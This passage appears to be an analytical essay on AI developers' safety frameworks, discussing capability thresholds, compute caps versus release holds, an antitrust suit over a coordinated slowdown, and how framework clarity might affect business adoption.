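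Companies may also stop just short of a threshold, or report that they have. An acceleration of 1.97 is practically the same as 2, yet "not yet by a factor of 2" would have reassured many readers. The closeness of the two figures doesn't show that Anthropic adjusted its research or its estimate to stay below 2, and in its private report Anthropic apparently considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic's wording reduces the incentive to stop just below the threshold because it also counts what the company expects, and a company at 1.97 whose progress is still speeding up should expect to pass 2.

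Lifland thinks decisions about whether to block a model will inevitably be contested, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He would rather cap companies' computing power for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety. Amodei is open to caps but prefers to block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold until safety has caught up, because this rewards developers for making their technology safer. The disagreement depends on whether evaluators can tell that safety has caught up. If they can't, developers will have an incentive to look safe, and a cap is the better choice. If they can, a cap would needlessly slow a careful company as much as a reckless one.

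I think a fixed minimum wait, with judgment about whether to extend it, is a reasonable compromise for research. Amodei's proposed law would set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Customers would prefer a maximum wait, since by the bad news principle the longest possible delay matters most to them. But a company that promised to release a model by a certain date, whatever its tests showed, would have a poor safety framework. A safer promise would be to keep existing models available while holding back the next one.

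### The antitrust suit

Shared commitments would solve part of the problem with rivals, but American competition law makes them risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

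Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI has since proposed common safety checks that developers would have to pass before going beyond agreed limits. Each company would then know what its competitors had to do, but the proposal does not set the exact threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

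The suit creates a problem for anyone who wants clear frameworks. The more exactly a company announces when it will hold back, the more it helps rivals plan, and the more the announcement may look like an invitation to coordinate. Calfee and Craswell's theory suggests that companies might over-comply if they fear large damages, for example by avoiding safety talks that a court would have allowed. A company that acts alone runs less legal risk, but its rivals may not follow.

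The government could reduce this uncertainty without relaxing the law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, which would be a form of leniency, but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would mainly add clarity. A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would make the antitrust question less important, because the companies would no longer have to agree among themselves to wait.

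### What earlier findings suggest about adoption

No study appears to have examined how the clarity of a company's safety framework affects adoption. Of the earlier findings, those on stability probably apply best to these frameworks. Wind developers distrusted renewable energy standards in states that had repealed a different law, and customers might similarly doubt the commitments of a company that keeps revising its framework. The trade results suggest that stability matters most to customers who can't recover their costs, such as a hospital that redesigns its records system around one model.

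The evidence from FDA guidance applies less well to AI companies' safety frameworks. Device makers gained because they learned what evidence to prepare, but an AI company's customers don't apply for approval. If Anthropic published the standard its filters must meet, customers would mainly be better able to predict when the next model would arrive. Outside test results might increase adoption more, since European hospitals used stents more as American trials reported results.

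Anthropic's release hold could provide a first test. If Anthropic announces an end date without changing its standard for the filters, researchers could compare spending on new AI projects by Anthropic's and OpenAI's business customers before and after the announcement. The comparison would work only if neither company launched a major model in the same weeks, and periods without such a launch have been rare in 2026.
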